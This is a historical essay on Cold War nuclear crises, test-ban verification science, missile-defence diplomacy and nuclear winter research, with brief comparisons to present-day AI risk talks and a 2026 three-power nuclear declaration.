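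Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building missiles. In October 1962 it had only about 20 R-16 intercontinental missiles and six launch pads for the older R-7, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Cuban missile crisis*. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, which had 1,054. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled in Time's *Breaking with Moscow* that whenever anyone objected to the build-up, somebody would ask, "Remember Cuba?" A deputy foreign minister said the country would never again tolerate such a humiliation.

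Some of this would have happened anyway, since the Soviet leadership had approved the R-36, one of the main new missiles, in April 1962. But Shevchenko's account is strong evidence against the idea that a shared scare leads to a shared conclusion. Soviet officials could sincerely fear an accidental war and want a hotline to help prevent one, while also concluding that their inferiority had forced them to back down and that they needed new missiles to correct it.

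### Dangers that stayed secret

The Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous than both sides remembered. Soviet nuclear warheads arrived in Cuba on 4 October 1962 and left on 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range weapons meant for use against an invading army. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet deployment, revealed these tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in January 1992, according to the Archive. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that if Soviet troops had fired them at American forces, the chance of American nuclear retaliation would have been "99%".

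A letter to The New York Review of Books soon challenged the claims from Havana, including that officers in Cuba could have fired the weapons without asking Moscow. Soviet documents have since confirmed that the warheads were in Cuba, but they also show that on 27 October Moscow forbade anyone to use them without its permission. Even bombing the larger missiles would have been more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew. American spy planes had found only five of the six launch positions, and the Belfer Center notes that Soviet forces could have retaliated from the sixth.

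Also on 27 October, American ships dropped signalling charges around B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to make it surface. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, described the incident at a Moscow conference in 1997, according to the National Security Archive. It reached a wider public in October 2002, when Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that only a third officer's intervention had prevented an attack. Witnesses differ on how close the captain came to firing. The Americans did not know of the danger. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October without knowing that it, too, carried a nuclear torpedo.

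The Soviet Union did act on one of these secret dangers. Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to calm Fidel Castro, promised the Cubans that they could keep the remaining weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he realised during the talks how dangerous the tactical warheads would be on the island, above all in Cuban hands. The Soviet Union took them home. Washington did not know the warheads existed, so it could not reward or imitate this restraint. Moscow did not need to know what the Americans believed, because it could remove the danger by itself, which a government in a race usually cannot do.

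### The false alarm and the exercise of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre south of Moscow, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. A 1971 agreement required each government to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects in a way that could risk nuclear war. Moscow apparently told Washington nothing, and the story came out only in the 1990s. Until then, the Soviet military could use the incident to correct its own system, but the Americans could not learn from it.

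About six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet intelligence watched the exercise, but neither side could tell how the other interpreted it.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board examined the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), declassified in 2015. The board pointed to an unusual halt in Soviet military flights and to nuclear-capable aircraft on alert in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also criticised American analysts for concluding in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

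The historian Simon Miles thinks those analysts were closer to the truth. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet intelligence recognised the exercise as an exercise. He also argued that RYaN, the KGB programme meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was still far from a working warning system. He found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

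The disagreement is partly about whether to look at the fears of military commanders or those of political leaders, since air commanders can prepare for an attack that the politicians above them don't expect. In 2021 the State Department published a memorandum in which Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer in Europe in 1983, described Soviet air units in Poland preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The memorandum supports the board's view of the military alert, but it is weak evidence of what the Politburo feared. Miles is probably right about the leaders, judging by what is public so far, though the most important Soviet papers remain closed.

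Whatever the extent of Soviet fear, President Ronald Reagan came to believe it was real. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that his government should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. Able Archer was not the only possible reason, since a television film about nuclear war had also depressed him and he had an election coming. Still, his case suggests that a leader may become more careful after learning that a rival is frightened, even if he overestimates the rival's fear.

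### An accident nobody could hide

When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak works in the Urals in 1957, the Soviet government hid the accident. The CIA received reports of it but also kept quiet, and no agreement followed. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and this time the wind carried radioactive material abroad. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

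Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, used a television address on 14 May to propose an international system of prompt warnings. In August Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly frank account of the disaster to a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force a month later.

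The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety. It covers all reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and various uses of radioactive materials. The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident. As information becomes available, it must add the accident's cause and likely development, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and any steps to protect people outside the site.

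Those details are specific enough for another government to check some of them with its own instruments, which is probably one reason the obligation is worth having. But it has large gaps. A country need not report an accident whose fallout stays inside its borders, as most of Mayak's did. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do it. Countries must report other accidents "forthwith", but the term sets no specific deadline, and there is no penalty for failing to report.

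The negotiations moved quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines in January 1985 on reporting such accidents, so diplomats did not have to invent the rules. The hotline's negotiators likewise had proposals from before the Cuban crisis. It also helped that a government gives up little by reporting a reactor fire that its neighbours will detect anyway. Governments would have much more to lose by reporting accidents through the AI incident channel that the United States and China are planning, because an AI accident may leave no trace abroad and reporting it may reveal what a laboratory can do.

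### One sentence, repeated

Reagan had been saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" for years before a Soviet leader joined him. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the idea to a 1982 address, while *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) points to his 1984 State of the Union speech. He used almost the same words before Japan's parliament on 11 November 1983, the day Able Archer ended. The statement seems to have reassured Moscow very little when only Reagan was making it.

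At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev put the sentence in a joint statement, so each had endorsed the same words in front of the other. Mint says the statement helped create the conditions for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them, and for the START I cuts of 1991. That seems plausible but hard to prove. The two men still failed to reach agreement at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 because of a dispute over American missile defence. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending for economic reasons, and he backed the sentence with concessions, including intrusive inspections.

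On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the sentence together. The full text, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints in Spanish, also includes a promise to maintain and strengthen national safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Vladimir Putin ordered its nuclear forces onto higher alert. The statement did not stop Russia from making nuclear threats. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in that war, but there is no good way to tell whether the statement had anything to do with it.

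Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) puts it in the last of four points, after United Nations reform, petroleum supplies and the legal immunity of officials. The meeting was a nearly ideal public event. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that Xi had said the sentence before the meeting. Ozimek found that the three governments' versions of the declaration differed mainly in the order of the names.

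The declaration also required almost nothing of the three leaders. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) points out that it contains no cuts and no timetable. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, and the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. The declaration also omits the 2022 promise about unauthorised and unintended use, which came closest to a fear of losing control.

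The declaration adds a pledge of three-way talks on nuclear risks but sets no date for them. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang) reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. If either comes about, the repetition will have been useful. Repeating the sentence is by now easy and commits a government to nothing, so a rival would learn much more from a refusal to repeat it.

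### Whether leaders learn restraint from fear

In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.–Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government uses new information to change its methods but keeps its goals, from complex learning, in which it recognises that its goals conflict and changes its priorities. Nye thought the superpowers had come to share more knowledge about the destructiveness of nuclear weapons and the need to control them than about what forces they should have. The Cuban missile crisis fits this quite well. The hotline was a new method, but both governments still wanted to prevail, so it was compatible with a missile build-up.

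Michael Cohen, another political scientist, gives fear a larger role. He argues in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017) that new nuclear powers tend to behave aggressively until their leaders come close enough to nuclear war to be frightened by it, and that these leaders then become more cautious. His main examples include Pakistan's Pervez Musharraf and Khrushchev, who provoked crises over Berlin and then Cuba before he turned to negotiation. But if caution depends on leaders' personal experience, it may be lost when they leave office. Within two years of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power.

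Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that even the people involved in a near miss may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission that had failed, succeeded or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one. In another task, participants decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover as a storm approached. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the odds of damage were the same.

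Later experiments with Matthew Cronin showed that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people told only that a hurricane had done no damage became less inclined to protect themselves. If the account included a sign that disaster had been close, such as a near miss by a falling tree, the effect could reverse. Choices about imaginary storms are very different from those Kennedy and Khrushchev faced, and the leaders Cohen studied had felt real fear. But most officials who later run a country's policy know a crisis only from other people's descriptions.

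McNamara took part in the American deliberations over Cuba, and he wrote for the Arms Control Association that for many years he considered it one of the best-managed foreign policy crises. He formed that view without knowing about the warheads or the torpedo. After the 2002 Havana conference, he drew a different lesson from the crisis, saying, "We're damn lucky to be here."

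## Soviet and American scientists on test detection and missile defence, 1958–1972

Rival governments can also try to agree on a technical fact before a crisis forces them to address it. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union asked scientists whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. The United States wanted a working system of controls before it would sign a test ban, but the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. On 28 April President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets took this sentence to mean that a treaty was coming and the talks were a formality, whereas the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

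### An agreement based on one explosion

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Three physicists represented the United States. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes one as opposed to a test ban, one as moderately in favour, and the chairman, James Fisk, as neutral. The State Department sent only three junior observers. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation. It also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, which fits the Soviet view that the meeting was really about a treaty.

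The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air or the sea. Explosions deep underground were harder, because only their seismic waves reach the outside world, and earthquakes produce those too. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every distant station should first record an upward movement, while an earthquake makes the ground drop first at some stations. The Western scientists wanted clear records from at least five stations before trusting this method. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

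Fedorov proposed a world network of 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to check the rest, between 20 and 100 a year. Both sides accepted this plan in a unanimous report but left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

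The conference also changed what some Americans believed about Soviet intentions. Herbert Scoville of the CIA recalled in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that many in the American delegation had expected the Soviets to use a ban as cover for secret tests. Every Western representative he discussed it with had since changed his mind. Fedorov's team had pushed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. It had also accepted foreign observers on some flights over Soviet territory, and 15 to 20 control posts inside the country, each with 30 or more staff. These concessions were difficult for a state as secretive as the Soviet Union, which made them evidence of sincerity, although none had yet been put into practice.

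### New data and the "big hole"

In October 1958, just before a pause in testing began, the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first movement of the ground was harder to make out. On 30 December American officials discussed a finding that the Geneva report's claims about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT" (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*). Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, wanted to tell the Soviets before the newspapers, because he thought publishing first would cast doubt on American motives. James Wadsworth, the chief negotiator, thought the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data.

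Wadsworth told Tsarapkin about the new data on 5 January 1959. For months the Soviets refused to consider it, on the grounds that the instruments were not exactly those specified in the Geneva report. Meanwhile, new American estimates suggested that detecting tests would be even harder. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, instead of 20 to 100. Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research organisation RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely.

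Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, helped present Latter's theory to the Soviets in late 1959. He later said that they "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets had already asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to get round it. The physics was largely sound, but presenting it revealed the Americans' suspicions and offended the Soviets.

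Barth found from the verbatim records of these talks that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The two delegations fitted different formulas to the same series of explosions. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The formulas nearly agree for 20 kilotons, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets expected 3,000. Part of the gap arose because the Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where signals tend to be faint. The Americans accused them of distorting the numbers.

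Both delegations were partly wrong. Formulas that seismologists worked out decades later, quoted by Richards and Zavales, give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, between the two estimates, and about 4.45 at what became the main Soviet test site. An explosion there would therefore have been easier to detect than either delegation claimed. Romney had also estimated that 100 to 500 of the ambiguous earthquakes each year would be in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. The Geneva experts had claimed too much on the basis of one test, but on this point their agreement was closer to the truth than the correction that wrecked it.

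The Soviet and American scientists more likely disagreed because they feared different mistakes than because they were following orders. The Americans feared missing a secret test, and the Soviets feared letting in spies as inspectors, so each side could sincerely read uncertain data in the way that felt safer. Barth found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell anyone to emphasise disagreement. Bethe and Latter both defended the cavity theory, even though they disagreed about a test ban. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal.

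### The case against missile defence

Scientists from the two blocs also met as private individuals at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. In 1962 three American and three Soviet participants suggested monitoring tests with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Within months the Soviet government offered to accept three on its territory, but the Americans wanted at least seven, as well as inspections. (American seismologists finally set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986.) Pugwash's influence on the Soviet negotiating position was direct and is easy to trace in this case, whereas on missile defence it was less direct and is harder to trace.

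In the early 1960s some American analysts came to believe that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), built to shoot down incoming missiles, would speed up the arms race. If one side deployed them, the other would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would add enough missiles to overwhelm the defence, probably for less than the defence cost. Both sides would then have spent more without becoming safer. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. They did not persuade the Soviet participants, whose government was building an ABM system around Moscow. The PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, sums up the Soviet view of the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

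A smaller Soviet–American study group went on discussing such questions. It first met off the record in June 1964, with the Harvard chemist Paul Doty chairing the American side, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged Soviet participation. This was an early Track 2 dialogue, a format that scientists have since used for AI. Its American members had good access to their own government. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, was present on 4 January 1967 when McNamara put the ABM question to President Lyndon Johnson, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). It is much harder to establish what the Politburo was being told, and by whom.

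### Kosygin says no

The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had heard the argument against ABMs before he met Johnson. In London in February 1967, he told British ministers that he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons. But he was appalled that the Americans compared the two by price, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". If nobody built defences, he said, the savings would go into offensive weapons. He also said that he did not want to develop ABMs either, because they were very costly. An American official copied the account of this conversation from the British record (State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967)).

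On 23 June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson had McNamara make the case for arms talks to Kosygin over lunch. Kosygin replied that he would agree only if the talks covered offensive as well as defensive weapons. McNamara said they would, and Johnson repeated this that afternoon, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Two days later Kosygin said again that the Americans seemed interested only in defences, and Johnson corrected him again (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*). Kosygin may have misunderstood the American position, or he may have found it useful to appear to. He also said there was little point in discussing military budgets while the Vietnam War continued.

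That August the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American ambassador to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people. Dobrynin had found him much more convincing in private, Thompson reported in a letter that the National Security Archive has published. This counts against the idea that a public event is the best way to create shared belief. An audience also makes any concession public, and Kosygin could hardly have admitted over lunch, with his foreign minister at the table, that the Moscow system was a mistake. It also did not help that in September, under pressure from Congress and the military, McNamara announced that the United States would build its own light ABM system, later called Sentinel.

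The study group met in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, with Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger among the Americans. A National Security Council note (1967) called the Soviet invitation "a sign of interest" but added that it could be "a fishing expedition" before official talks. In June 1968 the Soviet government said it was ready to negotiate. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. On 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

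### Did the scientists change Soviet minds?

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives American experts much of the credit for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler argues that they developed the theory of arms control, that their government adopted it, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. Adler calls these experts an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share an understanding of how a problem works and what to do about it, and who can therefore shape what a government takes its interests to be. Adler acknowledges that this community was a set of factions with some common ground. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, also concede that such experts' influence may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices the experts recommend.

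*Unarmed forces* (Evangelista 1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists affected Soviet policy. Dobrynin's talk with Thompson supports a modest version of this claim. Dobrynin complained that in discussions of missile defence, opponents of an agreement kept raising technical points that diplomats could not dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. Civilian scientists who had spent years arguing with Americans about ABMs could answer such points.

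The other explanations are partly convincing. Cost surely mattered, but Kosygin was already complaining about it in February 1967, so it does not explain why the Soviet position changed later. A country that finds ABMs too expensive can also stop building them without a treaty. Fear of American technology fits the timing better. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate rejected an attempt to delay Sentinel, and three days later Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready for talks. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) attributes much of the Soviet interest in talks to a wish to avoid an ABM race that would make the missile race worse. That wish is hard to separate from the scientists' influence, since the Americans had argued much the same at Udaipur.

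The treaty was also a good deal for Moscow, which had already overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles and could keep the defences around its capital. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office warned that critics would say Moscow's defences had some value against China, Britain and France, while the Americans had gained the right to a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". Nixon's advisers valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The two governments could have signed the same limits for different reasons, so the treaty is weak evidence that they had come to share a theory.

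The best-known Soviet document on the scientists' side is a September 1972 report in which Millionshchikov told his academy that Pugwash proposals had led to six international agreements, including the ABM Treaty (quoted in lecture slides from ICTP, an international physics centre in Trieste). The report has an obvious bias, because he was trying to justify continued state support for Pugwash, as ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out. Evangelista said in 1994 that there was less in the Soviet archives than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Papers now public show who met whom and which arguments Soviet scientists heard, but they do not include Politburo minutes in which a leader gives the American argument as his reason for wanting a treaty. The scientists probably helped Soviet officials understand and defend an agreement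 that the officials had come to want partly for other reasons. Bargaining interest alone would not explain why that agreement limited defences, which Kosygin had called the more peaceful kind of weapon.

Because the argument against ABMs was unofficial and did not depend on a number that the next test could change, Soviet officials could dismiss it in 1967 and take it up later without going back on their word. The Geneva experts had given both governments one agreed text in under eight weeks, but it included a five-kiloton threshold based on a single explosion. When the Americans tried to revise it, the Soviets took the revision for an attempt to escape a ban. The unofficial argument took longer to produce an agreement, and in the eight years between Udaipur and the treaty, the Soviet Union built much of its Moscow system and the United States began building a system of its own.

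## Nuclear winter and Soviet–American science in the 1980s

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists announced that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and chill much of the world, including countries that no missile had hit. The Americans named this nuclear winter. In the 1960s a government could think that missile defence would help whichever side built it, but the cold would reach the attacker's own fields. Two governments that believed in nuclear winter would therefore share a fear, and some of the scientists hoped they would act on it. The announcement came at a bad time for trust, in the same autumn as the Able Archer exercise and a few months after Reagan had called for a defence against all nuclear missiles.

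### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear explosions start fires directly, through their flash of heat, and indirectly, through broken gas pipes and electrical short circuits. In a city with enough to burn, these fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. The effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the soot rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but no rain forms in the stratosphere, where soot can stay for years. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot further, while the ground below gets darker and colder. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Even a short frost in the growing season can ruin crops.

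Scientists came to the idea of nuclear winter while studying other subjects. Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in Parade magazine, that he and his colleagues had first calculated how much volcanic dust cools the Earth. The work on smoke began separately, when the Swedish journal Ambio planned a special issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, an expert on the ozone layer, to cover the atmosphere (Martin 1988, *Nuclear winter: science and politics*). Crutzen and John Birks published *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* in 1982. They reasoned from records of forest fires that a million square kilometres of forest might burn, producing enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. Later studies estimated much smaller burned areas but kept the idea that smoke could matter more than dust.

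In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. The paper became known as TTAPS, after their initials. In many of its simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures could reach −15 to −25 °C.

The base case was a 5,000-megaton war with 10,400 weapons, in which about a fifth of the explosive power fell on cities and industry. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010, summarizes the results. The fires produced 225 million tons of smoke, which accounted for up to 90% of the lost sunlight. In the northern middle latitudes, sunlight fell by more than 95% for over a week, and temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

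Targets mattered more than total explosive power. A 3,000-megaton attack on missile silos that spared cities had milder effects, whereas 100 megatons on about 100 cities was enough to cause severe cooling. The city case used different assumptions about smoke, so the two are not strictly comparable. Sagan suggested that the threshold for a climatic disaster might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) argued for cutting the world's arsenals below any level that could cause such a disaster, which would have left only a small percentage of the weapons.

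TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not include winds or the difference between land and sea. The paper acknowledged that the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat, would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts. A better estimate required a three-dimensional model, and Soviet scientists were the first to publish one for nuclear winter.

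### The Soviet calculations

Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computer Center in Moscow, went to the United States in 1978 to study global weather models. On later visits he used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and he took home two versions of an American model. According to the CIA, he needed 40 hours to simulate one year on the Soviet BESM-6 computer, even with a highly simplified version. He estimated that the Cray would have taken about eight minutes.

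Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, probably directed Aleksandrov to work on nuclear winter in 1983. That April, the TTAPS team had presented its work near Boston to other scientists, including the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn. By August, Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had written a report in English for a conference in Erice, Italy. They calculated that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40 °C.

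The public announcement came at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, which included a 90-minute satellite link to Moscow. Speakers included Sagan, who described the dangers of the combined arsenals; Kirill Kondratyev, a Soviet specialist in atmospheric particles, who discussed the atmosphere; and the American biologist Paul Ehrlich, who covered the effects on living things (*Soviet participation*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1984). The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group whose representatives visited Moscow a few weeks later, reported that the Soviets were "much taken" with the satellite link.

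In December Velikhov and Aleksandrov appeared publicly with Sagan at a forum in Washington organised by Senator Edward Kennedy. Kennedy said the superpowers had built "a doomsday machine" and had to dismantle it, according to another report by the Federation of American Scientists. But Kennedy was a leading opponent of Reagan, and no one who could speak for the administration took part.

A larger group tested the idea in SCOPE–ENUWAR, the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War study of the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. About 300 scientists from some 30 countries took part, including Soviet and American climate modellers, and the committee met in Leningrad in May 1984. The project's two volumes, published in 1985, shifted attention from freezing temperatures to food shortages. Hunger caused by even fairly modest cooling and the collapse of trade could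 kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries outside the war.

SCOPE–ENUWAR had no mandate from governments, unlike the joint assessments they now commission on AI. A closer equivalent came in 1988, when the United Nations accepted without dissent a specially commissioned study of the climatic effects of nuclear war, according to Malone in *Nuclear Winter*. By then Reagan and Gorbachev had signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

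### How independent was the confirmation?

*Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), published by KAUST, the Saudi university where Stenchikov works, describes the Soviet reports as confirming the American results. The CIA thought the reports replicated those results without verifying them, because the Soviets had borrowed both the model and the data. Two models that agree about the cooling cannot confirm an estimate of smoke that they both use. The Soviet team also made the mistake of treating dust like smoke and assuming that the two together absorbed all the sunlight, when 50% to 70% was more reasonable. The CIA calculated that this was roughly equivalent to putting 700 million tons of smoke into the air, compared with 100 million to 300 million in TTAPS.

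The CIA's verdict deserves some caution, because the agency was assessing a rival's science for an administration that disliked the science's political implications. But it did credit the Soviets with two modest advances: the first three-dimensional test and, in 1984, a model in which the smoke moved. It also conceded in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet work original and independent. Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the Soviet Union. Kondratyev, who had spoken over the satellite link, suggested that Aleksandrov's conclusions went far beyond what his limited work justified.

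Aleksandrov told Soviet news agencies that even 100 megatons could mean the end of the human race or its reduction to a level below the prehistoric. According to the CIA, Soviet scientists privately admitted the errors and uncertainties. Western scientists were amazed at the difference. The agency concluded that the campaign was mainly aimed at foreign scientists, who might persuade their own publics and leaders that America had too many weapons. Caspar Weinberger (1985), Reagan's defence secretary, wrote in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, a report to Congress, that it was hard to tell Soviet scientists from propagandists on this subject. He complained that they had repeatedly ignored an American request for data from their nuclear tests before 1963 and from large fires.

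The scientists themselves also drew suspicion. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had Aleksandrov and some local clergy to brunch, and a newspaper reported it as a "secret talk". MacCracken told 1619 Education that when he later visited Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, who wanted to hear about the brunch. On 31 March 1985 Aleksandrov gave a talk in Córdoba, Spain, then went on to Madrid and disappeared, and nobody has established what happened to him.

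### Smaller estimates and better models

The science was also changing. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the Colorado centre Aleksandrov had visited, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in Foreign Affairs. In their three-dimensional model, which included the oceans' heat and let rain remove some of the smoke, a summer war now produced weather more like autumn than winter. They considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely and saw no sharp threshold at which disaster began. But they still thought the damage to farming could threaten more people than the explosions, so their conclusion was closer to SCOPE–ENUWAR's than the newspapers suggested.

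In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues on the TTAPS team described their 1983 projections as first-order estimates, which is fair for a model without oceans. The paper gave those projections as an average cooling of 10 to 25 °C over land and up to 30 to 35 °C in the continental interiors. Nuclear winter remained a credible idea, but the months of deep frost that had made it famous now looked like an extreme case.

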